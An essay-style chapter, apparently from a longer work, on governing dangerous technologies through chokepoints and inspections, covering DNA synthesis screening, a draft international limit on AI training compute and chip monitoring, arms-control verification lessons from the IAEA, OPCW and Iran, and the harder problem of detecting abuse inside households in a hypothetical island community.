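Biologists can order DNA from a company by sending it the genetic sequence they want. AI may help people design dangerous pathogens, but someone still has to turn the design into a physical molecule. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* therefore describes the companies that make DNA and RNA as one of the few chokepoints between knowing how to make a pathogen and being able to make one.

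Screening covers both the order and the customer. Gammack explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that companies like his use software to compare each DNA order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If the software finds a worrying match, the company looks into the customer, the customer's institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. The American health department also recommends, in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, that customers who pass such material on check the recipient and keep a record of the transfer.

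Many suppliers screen voluntarily under a protocol that their industry association wrote. Gammack calls this largely an honour system. Screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it may win customers from one that doesn't. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 per cent to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. These targets suggest that suppliers don't yet reach those levels. They also want attackers to be unsure which suppliers would let an order through. That is sensible, but it makes it harder for the public to check whether suppliers are screening properly.

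The software has weaknesses too. Gammack warns that matching against known pathogens becomes less reliable when AI can redesign a sequence and keep its dangerous function, or divide a design into parts that each look harmless. To recognise divided orders, suppliers would have to compare the orders they receive, which might give someone a record of everything every laboratory buys. Cryptography may let suppliers compare orders without revealing them.

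In the United States, the White House science office (OSTP) issued the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* in 2024. It told agencies to make federally funded researchers buy only from suppliers that screened orders. Suppliers were to search each order in stretches of 200 letters, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The Trump administration dropped the framework in 2025 and promised a stronger one. The replacement, NSTM-6, appeared on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit, sets out the new rules in its article *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

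Researchers with federal life-science funding must now buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 letters or more, verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test both the screening software and the suppliers, which could previously vouch for themselves. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

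The main gap is that a privately funded laboratory can still buy from anyone. A Senate bill, S. 3741, would close this gap. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, it would have the Secretary of Commerce require gene synthesis companies to screen orders and customers regardless of who pays. A House bill, H.R. 10197, is similar. Neither had become law when NTI urged Congress on 12 November to combine them. NTI also notes that a later administration could revise NSTM-6, and that NIST's work on it depends on funding.

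The policy also doesn't reach suppliers abroad that have no American customers. According to ChinaTalk, about 34 per cent of the world's DNA synthesis companies are in China, and buyers could send orders to wherever the rules are weakest. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes similar initiatives in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and says foreign companies may start screening to keep their access to the American market. A shared authority over every community would have an easier job than any of these governments because it could bind every supplier at once.

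Even complete coverage would leave other routes open. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), drawing on coverage in the journal *Science*, reports the biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall's observation that people can alter DNA in many ways that don't begin with synthesis. The technicians on Tern Island already have a virus and a working laboratory. If they can change the virus without ordering anything unusual, screening will miss them. Screening would still stop a less skilled person who needed to order the dangerous part. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomes the policy because it makes misuse harder.

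### AI chips

AI chips have a narrower supply chain than synthetic DNA. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want to use the chip supply chain to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. They think building it with present methods could lead to human extinction. Under their draft agreement, published in November 2025, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits how much computation anyone may use to train an AI model.

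The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer). Developers were already using more than that for some leading models in 2025, including about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Before a run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must submit its code and data and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. It may use only techniques from an approved list. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission.

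To enforce these limits, the coalition would have to know where the chips are. Anyone with more than the equivalent of sixteen H100s, a type of Nvidia processor, would have to keep them in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect hardly any private individuals. Someone running sixteen unmonitored H100s at half their maximum speed could reach the lower threshold of 10²² operations in about a week, but would need about two years to reach the upper threshold of 10²⁴.

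New AI chips are relatively easy to monitor. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of their most advanced processors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed for those processors, and two or three companies dominate production of the specialised memory. Monitors could follow each chip from the factory to the data centre. China is developing its own suppliers, but for now there are few factories to watch.

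Chips already in use are harder to find. Scher and colleagues insist on finding them, because the danger depends on how many unmonitored chips exist, even if most new ones go to monitored sites. A data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to detect from its size and electricity use. They think intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000, are unsure about 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100. The limit of sixteen is well below that. For small clusters, the coalition would depend on sales records, interviews with technicians and whistleblowers.

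Even so, the draft shows how much an authority could do without entering anyone's home. It would put inspectors and tamper-proof cameras in data centres to try to tell whether the machines were training a new model or running an old one. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments are not yet willing to sign such an agreement.

### How a chokepoint wears away

A computing limit becomes less useful as people learn to do more with less. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If an ability takes *C* operations today, then after *t* years it takes

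*C* / 3ᵗ.

After four years, training a model takes 1/81 of the original number of operations, so one that once needed 10²⁴ would need about 1.2 × 10²². That is close to the level below which no permission is needed. Sixteen unmonitored H100s could train it in nine days instead of two years, and a single H100 could do it in about five months.

To keep the same control over what people can train, the coalition would have to lower its limit of sixteen chips by the same factor of three each year, to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Scher and colleagues recognise that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued. They doubt that anyone could monitor them all, and think doing so would be wrong even if it were possible.

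Small differences in the yearly rate change the timetable a good deal. The rate of three is a historical average, and the other rates in the table are only for comparison.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Share needed after four years | Time until a 10²⁴ FLOP model needs only 10²² |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 1/16 | 6.6 years |
| Factor of 3 | 1/81 | 4.2 years |
| Factor of 5 | 1/625 | 2.9 years |
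| Factor of 10 | 1/10,000 | 2 years |

Progress also comes in jumps. According to the same 2024 estimate, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress. A similar jump under the agreement would cut the time sixteen chips need from two years to just over three months, perhaps before inspectors had heard of the new method.

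This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as chips. Their draft covers methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for spreading training over many small sites, and better AI chips. They think research bans are normally a bad idea, but that limiting computation alone would let AI keep improving through better algorithms.

A research ban needs a different kind of control, because people can develop ideas without buying anything. Under the draft, officials could interview researchers, track where people with relevant experience work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Even 80,000 would be only one in 100,000 of the world's population. But tracking people's jobs because of what they know, without suspecting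 them of wrongdoing, is still surveillance. It is far narrower than the Panopticon, and it may be necessary to avoid monitoring everyone else's computers.

The draft also assumes that training a new model is the dangerous step. As of August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models were not obviously capable enough to help much in creating superintelligence. If running an existing model could do serious harm, controls on training would come too late, and inspectors would have to check how chips were being used, which Scher and colleagues expect to be more invasive.

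Monitoring DNA suppliers can become less effective because benchtop machines let laboratories make DNA themselves instead of ordering it. To replace the supplier's check, NSTM-6 requires new machines to block any job that verified screening software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Many older machines have no such lock, however, and 王 reports that the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy them back or offer trade-ins.

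### What the communities keep to themselves

A community that buys no controlled inputs does not have to let anyone in. The monastery without a laboratory can ignore DNA screening, and the authority learns nothing about its prayers or schools. Tern Island gives up a little more privacy, because its suppliers know what its laboratory orders. Someone who read eight years of those orders could probably work out what the laboratory was studying. But they would not find out who goes to church, or that the farmer has locked up his niece, so the authority would need another way to enforce the harm floor.

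The communities that make the inputs lose much more privacy than the others. If one island built all the world's lithography machines, inspectors might work there permanently so that they could stay out of other communities. It would be fair for those communities to compensate the island, perhaps through the same levy that pays for air filters.

An authority that controls supplies can also use that control to bully people. Even without cameras, it could hold up Tern Island's orders until the church changed what it taught. Clear rules about when it may refuse a sale would help. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, sales of AI chips between members have a presumption of approval, so they normally go through. A community could ask for the same presumption, and for the right to appeal a refusal to someone other than the official who made it.

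Communities that make their own inputs avoid the suppliers' checks. To prevent this, the authority can control the machines that make the inputs. Scher and colleagues are stricter about chipmaking equipment than about chips because chips typically last a few years, while a factory can produce them for many. A country might also join the agreement, build up an industry and then leave. Sales of the equipment, even between members, would therefore need the consent of the whole governing council. But if a community can build the machines too, the authority has to inspect it or look for outward signs such as unusual electricity use. In an archipelago, this scrutiny would often fall on the communities that most want to be left alone, because they often want self-sufficiency most.

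### When the ingredients are everywhere

Bostrom's objection that such controls fail when the ingredients are already widespread is clearly right about "easy nukes", but it is less clear how many dangerous technologies are like that. A builder needs every essential ingredient, so the authority can block a weapon by controlling any one of them. If a weapon has five essential ingredients, and each has an independent one-in-two chance of being common, the chance that all five are common is 1/32, or about 3 per cent.

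Attackers can choose among recipes, so they need only one that avoids the monitored inputs. If there were fifty independent ways to make an equally destructive weapon, each with a 3 per cent chance of using only common ingredients, the chance that at least one did so would be about 80 per cent. These figures are invented, and real recipes overlap, but they illustrate why someone who expects few routes to mass destruction should have more faith in chokepoints than someone who expects many.

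How common an ingredient is also depends on when the authority starts to control it. Scher and colleagues warn that waiting lets chips spread and makes them harder to track, and the same is true of benchtop DNA machines. The best time to act is before anyone has found the dangerous use, but that is also when the case for acting is weakest. Bostrom's suggestion that a few closely monitored companies provide all DNA synthesis would inconvenience every honest laboratory to prevent a weapon that might never exist. That seems reasonable if screening stays cheap and quick, but the same restriction would be harder to justify for a material as widely used as window glass.

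If a banned activity requires no scarce materials, machines or suppliers, the authority must rely on defence or on watching people. Even for DNA, Gronvall calls screening only one tool among many. According to 王, Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and for preparing hospitals, which would help against a pandemic whether or not it was deliberate.

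## What do arms-control inspections show about checking a ban on someone else's territory?

A supplier's records show what Tern Island's laboratory bought, but somebody has to visit to find out what the technicians did with it. States have admitted foreign inspectors to nuclear plants, chemical factories and missile bases for decades, although they guard their secrets at least as closely as the island's elders do. Their experience is a good guide to how a shared authority could check a technology restriction inside a community that would rather keep outsiders away.

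### Counting nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites under agreements with individual states. Nearly all members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that have no nuclear weapons have promised to declare all their nuclear material and to let the agency check the declaration. The agency tries to detect any diversion of material to weapons early enough for other states to react, and hopes that the risk of detection will deter governments from trying.

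Inspectors start with the building. As NTI explains in a tutorial, they compare the design that the state submitted with what they find at the site, to confirm that nobody has misused the plant. They then audit the material much as an accountant audits a bank. If *B* is the opening stock, *I* is what arrives, *O* is what leaves and *E* is the closing stock, the material unaccounted for is

*B* + *I* − *O* − *E*.

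This should be zero, but scales are imperfect and some material sticks to pipes. Suppose a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements are off by 1 per cent. Its records could then show 80 kg missing when nobody had taken any, and a theft of 20 kg could be mistaken for measurement error.

The agency uses a "significant quantity" to judge how much a discrepancy matters. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* reports that the agency defines this as roughly the amount of material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, including an allowance for manufacturing losses. An error of 80 kg at the plutonium plant is therefore ten significant quantities, which is far too much for the agency to rely on bookkeeping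 alone.

Inspectors therefore also put seals on containers and equipment, and install cameras in places such as spent-fuel storage ponds. If a seal is intact and the footage has no gaps, inspectors don't need to measure the contents again. In 2023 the IAEA verified 26,000 seals, maintained 1,376 cameras and carried out 3,136 verifications in the field. The cameras are a form of surveillance, but they record nuclear material in rooms where few people work and nobody lives.

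How often International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors visit depends on how quickly a state could turn diverted material into a bomb. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the agency assumes that the state has already built and tested everything except the nuclear components. The remaining work might take days with plutonium metal and up to a year with low-enriched uranium. An authority inspecting Tern Island would need a similar estimate for viruses. If the technicians could finish their work in two months, an annual visit would often come too late.

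### How many items to check

Inspectors seldom have time to measure everything in a store, so they choose items at random. Suppose a store holds *N* containers and someone has altered *r* of them. If inspectors check *n*, each altered container escapes with probability 1 − *n*/*N*, and the chance that all of them escape is roughly (1 − *n*/*N*)ʳ. To reduce that chance to β, inspectors need to check about

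*n* = *N* × (1 − β^(1/*r*)).

If 10 of 200 containers have been altered and inspectors accept a 5 per cent chance of missing them all, they need to check 200 × (1 − 0.05^0.1), or about 52 containers, which is roughly a quarter of the store.

The number ten comes partly from the significant quantity, which is 8 kg for plutonium. If each container holds 0.8 kg, a thief would have to empty ten to get that much. He could instead take 5 per cent from each of the 200 containers. Every container the inspectors chose would then be short, but they would notice only if their instruments could detect a 5 per cent shortfall. Inspectors therefore combine quick checks of many containers with precise measurements of a few.

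The method works much less well when violations are rare:

| Altered containers among 200 | Containers to check for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 20 | 28 |
| 10 | 52 |
| 5 | 90 |
| 2 | 155 |
| 1 | 190 |

The number of items inspectors must check depends more on the share that has been altered than on the size of the store. If 100 of 2,000 containers (5 per cent) were altered, inspectors would need to check only about 59 for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. But if one of 1,000 communities were hiding a forbidden laboratory, inspectors would have to search 950 for the same chance of visiting the right one, and they would still have to recognise the laboratory.

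### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

A random sample can include only what the state has declared. Iraq had a safeguards agreement, and in the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha and found the declared material in order. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider access, and they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha, in buildings the earlier inspectors had not visited. When the postwar inspectors tried to stop trucks carrying enrichment equipment away from a site near Falluja, Iraqi guards fired warning shots.

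The agency responded with the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, which a state can add to its safeguards agreement. The state then declares much more, including its uranium mines, its factories for centrifuge parts and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors gain "complementary access" to more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, or two hours for a building on a site they are already visiting. They can wipe surfaces with a cloth and analyse the dust, since even tiny particles may reveal uranium enrichment nearby. The protocol bars them from using these powers to check every declaration as a matter of routine. For many places outside nuclear sites, they need an unresolved question or an inconsistency before they can ask to enter.

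The protocol is voluntary. By June 2025, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had it in force, according to the IAEA. For 2024, the agency drew conclusions of varying strength about 175 of 190 states. *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* (Energy Jobline, 2025), which reprints the agency's findings, reports that the IAEA judged all nuclear material to be in peaceful use in only 75 states. For 61 others with the protocol, it could vouch only for declared material because it was still checking for anything undeclared.

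The 15 states about which the International Atomic Energy Agency drew no conclusion had an old form of exemption for countries with little or no nuclear material. A monastery without a laboratory would reasonably want a similar exemption. But if nobody ever checks exempt communities, someone planning to break the ban will want to join one.

### Chemical weapons and the challenge inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers an industry that is much larger than the nuclear one and makes mostly harmless products. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watched states destroy their declared stockpiles, and they make routine visits to declared factories that handle chemicals of concern. The factory normally gets a few days' notice. Inspectors compare its records with its equipment and check that it is not making banned chemicals.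 Governments accept routine visits fairly easily because a routine visit is not an accusation.

For undeclared sites, the convention provides for challenge inspections, in which one member can have inspectors sent at short notice to any place in another member's territory. The inspected state has no right to refuse, but it can use managed access to shield unrelated secrets while the inspectors check whether it is complying.

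1. The accusing state names the site and gives its reasons. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection within twelve hours, but only by a vote of three-quarters of its members.
2. The OPCW notifies the inspected state at least twelve hours before the team reaches the country.
3. The inspected state takes the team to the edge of the site within 36 hours of its arrival. It records the vehicles that leave, and inspectors can search them for relevant evidence, though not people or their private cars. This is some protection against a repetition of Falluja.
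4. The team and its hosts negotiate what the inspectors may see. They must get inside the perimeter within 108 hours of reaching the country.
5. Inside, the hosts can clear papers from desks, cover equipment and log off computers. They can restrict chemical tests to whether a banned substance is present, or let inspectors choose some rooms at random instead of entering them all. If they withhold anything, they must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern in another way.
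6. The team has up to 84 hours to finish unless the hosts agree to more. The executive council then considers its report, and also whether the accusing state abused its right to ask.

Managed access works because inspectors have a narrow question to answer. A company can hide the recipe for a new drug and still show that a tank contains no nerve agent. The timetable is a greater weakness. Twelve hours' notice plus up to 108 hours of delay can give a site five days to prepare. Two technicians could easily sterilise a laboratory bench in that time, though nobody could dismantle a uranium enrichment plant without leaving traces.

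As far as the public record shows, no state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. An accuser might have to reveal how it learned about the site, and could face a challenge in return. If inspectors found nothing, the accused state would look innocent even if it had removed the evidence before they arrived. Governments have preferred milder procedures. After Syria joined the convention in 2013, OPCW staff spent years asking about gaps in its declaration, and separate teams investigated chemical attacks.

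An inspection power that nobody uses may still deter a government from building a secret factory, since the government cannot be sure that the power will stay unused. The threat probably weakens each time members have good evidence of a violation but do not ask for an inspection. An archipelago could reduce this problem by letting the shared authority start inspections itself, so that no island would have to accuse a neighbour it depends on for trade.

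### Why biological weapons have no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 and has no verification system. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. When diplomats finished the text in 1971, many governments doubted that germ weapons were very useful in war, and the Soviet Union opposed inspections on its soil. The Soviet Union then built a huge secret programme, partly under cover of a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. In 1979 anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western governments learned the scale of the programme largely from defectors.

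In the 1990s, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol for checking compliance through declarations, visits and investigations. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose confidential information about American companies and biological defence work.

The American objection was partly self-interested, but the technical difficulty is real. The convention allows germs and toxins in types and quantities that have a peaceful justification. Anthrax in a freezer is not proof of a violation, because vaccine developers need it. There is also no useful significant quantity for germs. An inspector can ask where 8 kg of plutonium went because plutonium does not multiply, but a few surviving cells can replace a destroyed culture within days. An inspector at Tern Island's sheep-vaccine laboratory would face all these problems.

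Inspectors can sometimes uncover a hidden programme by comparing what a government has bought with what it can account for. In Iraq in the 1990s, a UN team discovered that the government had imported tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which bacteria multiply, and could not explain where much of it had gone. Hospitals would have needed only a small part of it. Under pressure, Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had run a biological weapons programme. The same check would work on Tern Island if the technicians needed unusual amounts of any material, but two people with a virus that spreads by itself may need very little compared with a state preparing for war.

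### How often to inspect

Game theorists have studied how often an authority needs to inspect since the 1960s, using what they call an inspection game. One player chooses whether to cheat and the other whether to inspect. Suppose a community gains 1 if it breaks the rule undetected. If inspectors catch it, it gets no gain and pays a penalty of 9. An inspection uncovers a violation 80 per cent of the time. If *q* is the chance of an inspection, cheating is worth on average

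(1 − 0.8*q*) × 1 − 0.8*q* × 9 = 1 − 8*q*.

This reaches zero at *q* = 1/8, so inspecting 12.5 per cent of the time is just enough to remove the incentive to cheat. This matches the earlier rule that *p* × *F* must exceed *G*, with *F* set to 10 to include the lost gain and *p* set to 0.8 × 0.125, or 10 per cent. The authority can announce the rate but must keep the dates secret, or communities will cheat between visits.

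At that rate, a thousand communities with one declared laboratory each would receive 125 inspections a year, so most would not be inspected in any given year. The IAEA's verifications in 2023 averaged about four and a half days in the field. If the communities' inspections took as long, the archipelago would need about 570 days of fieldwork a year, which a handful of inspectors could manage.

The calculation fails if no penalty would deter the technicians on Tern Island, because inspections can then only stop them physically. A 10 per cent chance of discovery would let nine in ten such projects go ahead. Even if inspectors visited every laboratory once during every project, they would miss one project in five. Three visits would miss only 0.8 per cent (0.2³) if each had an independent chance of success, but repeat visits would not help if the technicians kept the virus in a barn that the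 inspectors never enter.

The penalty also has to follow the discovery. Suppose a community that is caught always loses its gain but pays the penalty of 9 only with probability *s*. Cheating is then worth 1 − 0.8*q* × (1 + 9*s*), and the authority has to inspect more often to make up for its weakness:

| Chance that a caught violator pays the penalty | Inspection rate needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 12.5% |
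| 50% | 23% |
| 10% | 66% |
| 0% | No rate is enough |

### When the inspectors cannot get in

In Iran, both inspectors' access and punishment for violations have become doubtful. Iran never fully bound itself to the Additional Protocol, and it stopped applying it on 23 February 2021, according to a chronology by ABC 17 News. The IAEA kept some access to declared sites. On 12 June 2025 its board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement for failing since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material at several sites, according to Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), an Iranian news site's version of a later IAEA report. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined in. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation.

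By November 2025, IAEA inspectors had returned to many of the sites that the attacks had spared, but not to the bombed ones (IAEA, 2025). A new war broke out in February 2026. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported on 19 November that, a year and a half after the first strikes, Iran had still not let inspectors return to the facilities bombed in 2025. In the previous quarter, they had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power station. *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026) reports that they have never inspected an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025.

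The agency has also lost track of Iran's highly enriched uranium. Before the strikes it estimated that Iran had about 440 kg enriched to as much as 60 per cent, which contains roughly ten significant quantities. Inspectors call an unbroken record of where material is "continuity of knowledge". Once they have lost it, they cannot restore it just by switching the cameras back on, because they would have to find the uranium and measure it again. The agency therefore cannot rule out that Iran is building a bomb, although, as Tabnak also points out, the gap in the record does not prove that it is.

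In September 2026 the agency's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the council is unlikely to act because Russia and China opposed the resolution and can veto any penalty. In the table's terms, *s* is low. Iran had already suffered heavy sanctions and air strikes, but these were only loosely connected to what inspectors found.

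Iran told the UN nuclear agency that talks on monitoring could not go ahead under threat of attack, but said it would resume full cooperation when conditions allowed, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). In late November its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, as The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026) reports. A government has less reason to declare its sites if it expects enemies to bomb them, though this does not excuse hiding uranium. A shared authority would have to protect the places that communities open to it and keep their layouts secret from hostile neighbours.

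American and Russian inspections have stopped. The 2010 New START treaty limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and let it inspect the other's nuclear bases up to 18 times a year, as Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) recounts. On a typical visit, inspectors chose a missile and counted the objects on its nose, which the hosts could cover. Confirming that a covered object is a warhead requires other techniques, some of which use ideas from cryptography.

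The pandemic halted these visits in 2020, and they did not resume after the invasion of Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026, leaving the two countries without a limit on their strategic arsenals for the first time in decades (Lewis and Stein, *(Just Like) New START is Over*, 2026). Russia had offered to keep the limits for a while, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). On 19 November 2026 the presidents of all three countries promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their statement contained no steps towards new limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

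### What would work on Tern Island

A system of declared sites would suit the islanders well. Tern Island would declare its laboratory, the equipment in it and its purchases, and inspectors would ordinarily have no reason to enter the church or the farmhouse. The authority could also occasionally visit a few communities that claim to have nothing to declare.

Inspections could become more intrusive as the evidence grew stronger. The authority might begin with the laboratory's records, then visit at a few days' notice, and enter an undeclared building only if it had a specific reason for suspicion. Managed access would work in a barn or a house much as it does in a factory. A family could put away its letters and cover its shrine before inspectors looked for incubators and took swabs, and the tests could be limited to listed pathogens. A five-day delay would be far too long for a virus. A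 delay of a few hours might be short enough, but it would give the family less time to prepare.

Communities could also inspect one another. Under New START, each side knew that the other could use any right of access it claimed, so neither had much reason to ask for more than it would tolerate. If islanders took turns on inspection teams, and those teams could also inspect the authority's own laboratories, the elders of Tern Island would have some assurance that the rules were not aimed at them. But reciprocity under New START depended partly on power, because if one side stopped cooperating, the other could do the same and keep its missiles ready. Tern Island would have nothing to threaten inspectors with if they came every week and copied down the sermons, so it would need a court that could stop them, a limit on the number of visits without new evidence, and penalties for abusive requests.

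The same imbalance would spare the authority what has happened in Iran. States are inspected only with their consent, and they can withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice. North Korea said it was withdrawing in 2003, three years before its first nuclear test. A shared authority need not let a community leave the technology restriction, because the ban protects outsiders. If the elders locked the laboratory, the authority could stop supplies and, if the danger were serious enough, send in inspectors by force. It still should not treat a refusal as proof of guilt, particularly in a community that objects to all visitors.

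Small operations are a harder problem, because most of what inspectors do well depends on large plants, stocks they can weigh and governments with a lot to lose. The sect Aum Shinrikyo had none of these when it made the nerve agent sarin at its rural compound in the 1990s. On 1 January 1995 a newspaper reported that police had found traces of sarin by-products nearby. The sect destroyed most of its stock and disguised the plant, but police did not search the compound until after sect members had released sarin on the Tokyo subway on 20 March. A prompt challenge inspection might have prevented the attack, because the traces had already given a reason to look there. If the technicians on Tern Island leave no traces outside and buy nothing unusual, inspectors will need a lead from someone who knows them.

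## Why is abuse inside a community harder to detect than a banned technology?

Abuse is harder to detect than a banned technology because it needs no scarce ingredient and usually happens in somebody's home. The technicians on Tern Island need a laboratory, which an inspector can locate before arriving, while the farmer who locks up his niece needs only an outbuilding and a padlock. If the three thousand islanders live four to a household, an inspector would have one laboratory to check for the technology and 750 homes to check for abuse.

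| Feature | Banned technology | Abuse of an insider |
|---|---|---|
| Physical trace | Equipment, purchases, particles and waste, though a small virus project may leave little | Injuries that heal, or that never show |
| Location | Usually a plant or laboratory | Usually a home |
| Possible sites on Tern Island | One laboratory, and some barns that could hide another | 750 homes and their outbuildings |
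| Victim's dependence on the offender | None, because most victims would be strangers on other islands | Often food, shelter and family |
| Agreement on what counts as a violation | Nearly everyone condemns a plague, though some laboratory work is ambiguous | People disagree about where discipline ends and abuse begins |
| Harm done by one missed case | Possibly billions of deaths | Grave harm to one person or a few |

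### Fewer clues and more places to look

Bostrom writes that the chance of stopping a weapon-builder depends on how long the preparations take, how visible they are, and whether anyone can tell them apart from behaviour that should stay legal. Abuse needs almost no preparation, happens indoors, and can look like strictness or care. The farmer's neighbours think the girl is unwell, and a girl who really was unwell would also stay out of sight.

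Uranium dust can reveal an enrichment plant long after the work has stopped, whereas most bruises fade within weeks. Offenders can also switch to methods that an inspector looking only for injuries will miss. Petersen (2018), in *Factor interaction in prevention of torture*, draws on his time as vice-chair of the UN body that inspects prisons. He observes that in countries where outsiders have some access to information, torturers use methods that leave no physical marks, such as suffocating people with a plastic bag or depriving them of sleep.

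Even an inspector who sees everything may not get others to agree that what happened was abuse. Petersen describes governments that deny torturing anyone and relabel what they do as excessive force or "enhanced interrogation techniques". The elders of Tern Island could similarly agree with an inspector that a boy was punished by going without food for two days, but call it a penance rather than abuse. Technology bans raise similar disputes, but further tests and records can often settle what the technicians were doing.

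The authority has one advantage in detecting abuse, because the victim usually knows about it and wants it to stop. But the niece may not tell the inspector, because she depends on the farmer for food and will be alone with him again after the inspector leaves.

### Why the authority can afford to miss some cases

Suppose that each of Bostrom's 8,000 plotters has a 1 per cent chance of devastating civilisation if nobody stops him. An authority that stops half of them leaves 4,000, and disaster is practically certain. If it stops 99 per cent, 80 remain, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

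1 − 0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 55 per cent.

Stopping half the cases of abuse prevents roughly half the harm, so a system that stops only some cases is still worth having. Sampling, deterrence and punishment after the fact can all help.

The farmer, for example, should give up if he thinks his chance of discovery is above one in ten. If a visit to an abusive home uncovers the abuse half the time, the authority can achieve that chance by visiting a random fifth of homes each year. On Tern Island that means 150 homes, or about three a week. Across a thousand such islands it means 150,000 home visits a year, even though the authority can tolerate many more missed cases of abuse than of banned technology. By comparison, 125 laboratory inspections were enough to deter an ordinary cheat.

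Abuse that continues for years gives the authority repeated chances to discover it. A 10 per cent chance of discovery each year becomes about 41 per cent over five years. That may deter many abusers, but a victim whose abuser was not deterred would wait about ten years on average for discovery.

Abuse is also likely to be much more common than plots to destroy the world, which makes a warning more believable. Suppose serious abuse occurs in 15 of the 750 homes. The detector that flagged a thousand innocent people for every plotter would flag all 15 and, on average, fewer than one innocent household. A real method would be much less accurate. If it caught 80 per cent of cases and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of other homes, it would flag 12 abusive households and about 37 innocent ones. That ratio is far better than in the search for plotters, but an investigation might still turn neighbours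 against an innocent family.

The lower standard is based on what the archipelago can survive, which gives the niece no reason to accept being one of the missed cases. It also doesn't give officials a right to enter 150,000 homes. Even if a certain detection rate requires those searches, their harm may outweigh the benefit of achieving it.

### Visits to people who cannot leave

Prisons offer the closest test of whether visits can protect people from those who control them. Prisoners depend on their guards, much of the abuse leaves no trace outside the building, and officials have reasons to deny it. The United Nations' *Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture* (2002) provides for visits by an international Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture and by a "national preventive mechanism", an independent inspectorate that each member state must establish. Ninety-six states have joined,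 according to Scoop's *UN Torture Prevention Body Announces 2026 Visit Plan As Liquidity Challenges Persist*.

The articles on visits let the visitors choose which places to enter and whom to interview, though they do not use the word "unannounced". The Subcommittee tells a government its programme so that the government can make practical arrangements, but the governor of a particular prison need not know that the team is coming. The government can object to a visit only while urgent and compelling grounds, such as serious disorder in the prison, prevent it, and declaring a state of emergency is not enough.

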